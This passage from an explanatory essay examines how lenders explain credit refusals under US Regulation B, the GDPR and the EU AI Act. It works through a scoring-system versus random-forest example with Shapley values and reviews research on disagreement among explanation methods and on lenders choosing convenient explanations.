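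In its official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection to creditworthiness is unclear, such as "age of automobile". If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

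The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. The applicant then knows which entry to check for errors, but not what would have changed the decision.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. The CFPB does not accept this list in place of the reasons for refusal. Explaining a score therefore does not necessarily explain the decision, either legally or mathematically.

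The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gave guidance on applying these duties to complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with a later circular on the use of sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and the official interpretation contains no exemption for complex models. The withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumer lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation.

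### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The leading case on what this means began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal apparently found the opposite.

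A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which that value stays the same. A point-scoring system, or an EBM without pair functions, stores almost exactly this information.

The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company still has this duty when its model is complex. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her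 data would have changed the result.

A lender therefore doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons merely by publishing a glass-box model. A lender that sent an applicant thousands of entries from an EBM's lookup tables would probably fail, while one that used a forest and supplied an accurate counterfactual might succeed.

The judges also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

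The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk AI systems to make decisions about people. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article's wording, unlike that of the GDPR right in CK's case, doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

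Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the Act was amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards. The amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit assessment to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 86, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general starting date has not moved. On that reading, the right under Article 86 already applies. But a lender might reply that it has no high-risk obligations until December 2027, so the position remains uncertain.

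### Three models and one refused applicant

Suppose applicant C has a low income, a past default and long employment. In the loan forest, one tree out of three votes to approve C, so the loan is refused. A scoring system with one point per good feature and a pass mark of two also gives C one point and refuses the loan. The two models give every applicant the same total, so any difference between their refusal notices must come from the method of explanation.

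The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare C's points on each factor with the average among applicants whose total score was at or just above the passing minimum, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which C fell furthest below the average.

Suppose the lender has 100 past applicants. Forty have all three good features and ten have none. Ten lack only a high income, two lack only a clean record, and eight lack only long employment. Twenty have only a high income, two have only a clean record, and eight have only long employment. The table shows how much each factor changes C's total, in points or votes.

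| Method | Comparison group | Income | Record | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system, or forest with interventional Shapley values | applicants who just passed | −0.50 | −0.90 | +0.40 |
| Scoring system, or forest with interventional Shapley values | all applicants | −0.70 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Forest with conditional Shapley values | all applicants | −0.59 | −0.87 | +0.56 |

Even for the scoring system, the main reason C is given depends on the comparison group. If C is compared with applicants who just passed, the main reason is the past default, because 90% of that group have a clean record but only half have a high income. If C is compared with all applicants, it is the low income, because a high income is more common than a clean record among them.

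For the forest, the lender also has to choose a value function, the rule for what the model predicts when some features are unknown. With the conditional version, the past default again ranks first. Only a quarter of applicants with a past default have long employment, compared with 60% of all applicants, so learning of the default also lowers the expected employment vote. C's long employment then gets extra credit because it is unexpected.

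The method's effect on the notice also depends on how many reasons the notice gives. If it gives only one, that would be either income or the credit record, depending on the method, but if it gives two, it would mention both under every method and only their order would change. With dozens of features, even a list of four reasons could contain different factors under different methods.

An additive model works like the scoring system, with the heights of its curves in place of points. If the model also includes functions of two features, the lender again has some choice in how to rank the reasons. Suppose that, compared with applicants who just passed, C loses 0.5 on the income curve, 0.9 on the record curve and 1.0 in a table for income and debt. If the lender splits the 1.0 equally between income and debt, income comes first with a total of 1.0. If it lists the table separately, the combination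 of income and debt comes first and income alone comes last.

The lender could avoid comparison groups by giving exact reasons for the decision. C's low income and past default were together enough for refusal, and a change in either would have led to approval. This notice would be accurate for both the scoring system and the forest, and it resembles the kind of answer the Court of Justice suggested. With a larger forest, the lender might have many equally valid reasons to choose from.

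### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used feature attributions. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They used "disagreement" to mean differences in which features ranked highest, in the order of those features, or in whether a feature counted for or against the outcome.

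The researchers turned these descriptions into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both. For applicant C, the interventional and conditional values based on all applicants have the same top two features in opposite order, so their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

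Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data, including COMPAS records with seven features and German credit records with 20. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, perhaps because there were more features to rank. Sampling error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed.

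The evidence on forests is more limited because four of the six methods need gradients, which tree ensembles don't provide. That left only LIME and KernelSHAP to compare, and they disagreed about as much on forests as on boosted trees.

In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of responses, they judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they chose it about two thirds of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition can lead people to discard the explanation that reveals a surprising fault in the model.

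The paper reports that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb for resolving disagreements at work or no way to resolve them. Only 14 people responded. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measures such as fidelity.

LIME and Shapley values measure different things, so they can disagree without either having failed, and their agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make refusal notices more consistent, but it wouldn't show applicants which facts determined the decision.

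### When the explainer has an interest

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative contexts, such as a data scientist looking for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, such as a lender facing a complaint. The data scientist can learn from conflicting explanations, but the lender may prefer whichever one is hardest to contest. They argue that by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the reference data or the model itself, a lender can influence an explanation without stating anything obviously false.

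A single prediction can have several different explanations. When four methods explained one boosted-tree prediction about a person's income, two of them gave the greatest weight to different features. In the German credit data, each applicant had more than 100 counterfactuals. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their Shapley values could differ markedly even for a person who got the same prediction from both. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate post hoc explanations.

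Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. A counterfactual or sufficient reason is still either true or false, but when 100 counterfactuals are true, a lender can pick the one least likely to prompt a complaint. The lender might mention the size of the loan and leave out the applicant's age.

They therefore advise an outside examiner to ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. The examiner needs permission to query the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and can use the same permission to look for discrimination without the lender's help. This is good advice for a regulator, but a single applicant rarely has such access and still needs to be given a reason in order to contest the decision.

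Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to misrepresent, but they knew of no research testing them in adversarial settings. In C's case, the scoring system's owner could choose between two main reasons without changing any points in the system, which is some reason for caution.

### Proxies, gaming and fixed methods

A transparent model can discriminate even when the reason given for a refusal is accurate. Suppose a scoring system awards 20 points for living in certain postcodes, where 60% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live. If the groups are otherwise alike, the first group's average score is eight points higher. A refusal notice might correctly give postcode as a reason, but the applicant couldn't tell from it that postcode partly stands in for ethnicity.

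The open scoring table shows an examiner which term to investigate, but to measure the effect, the examiner needs data on ethnicity, or a good estimate of it, whatever the type of model. Data-protection law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows more organisations to process it to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under safeguards.

Publishing a rule may also help people game it. If a lender gives points for having several bank accounts, applicants can open new ones without becoming more likely to repay. The points would then predict repayment less well. An accurate counterfactual from a forest carries the same risk, because it also shows applicants what to change. But someone who pays off a debt to gain points may really be a safer borrower. The US rule that lets lenders name a factor without explaining its effect limits gaming,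 but it also leaves honest applicants without advice on what to change.

A lender's freedom to choose among explanations is easier to restrict. A regulator could require every lender to choose its method, comparison group, value function and number of reasons in advance, and to disclose them. The CFPB already restricts the choice partly, by naming two acceptable comparisons for scoring systems and requiring any other method to give substantially similar results. If the lender had to compare C with the applicants who barely passed and use interventional Shapley values, the main reason for refusing C would be the past default under both the scoring system and the forest.

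Fixed settings would also let an examiner check a notice by recalculating it. Other comparisons could still be correct, though, and the lender would still choose the model. A lender with several equally accurate forests could pick the one whose reasons are easiest to defend, unless the regulator also requires it to justify that choice.
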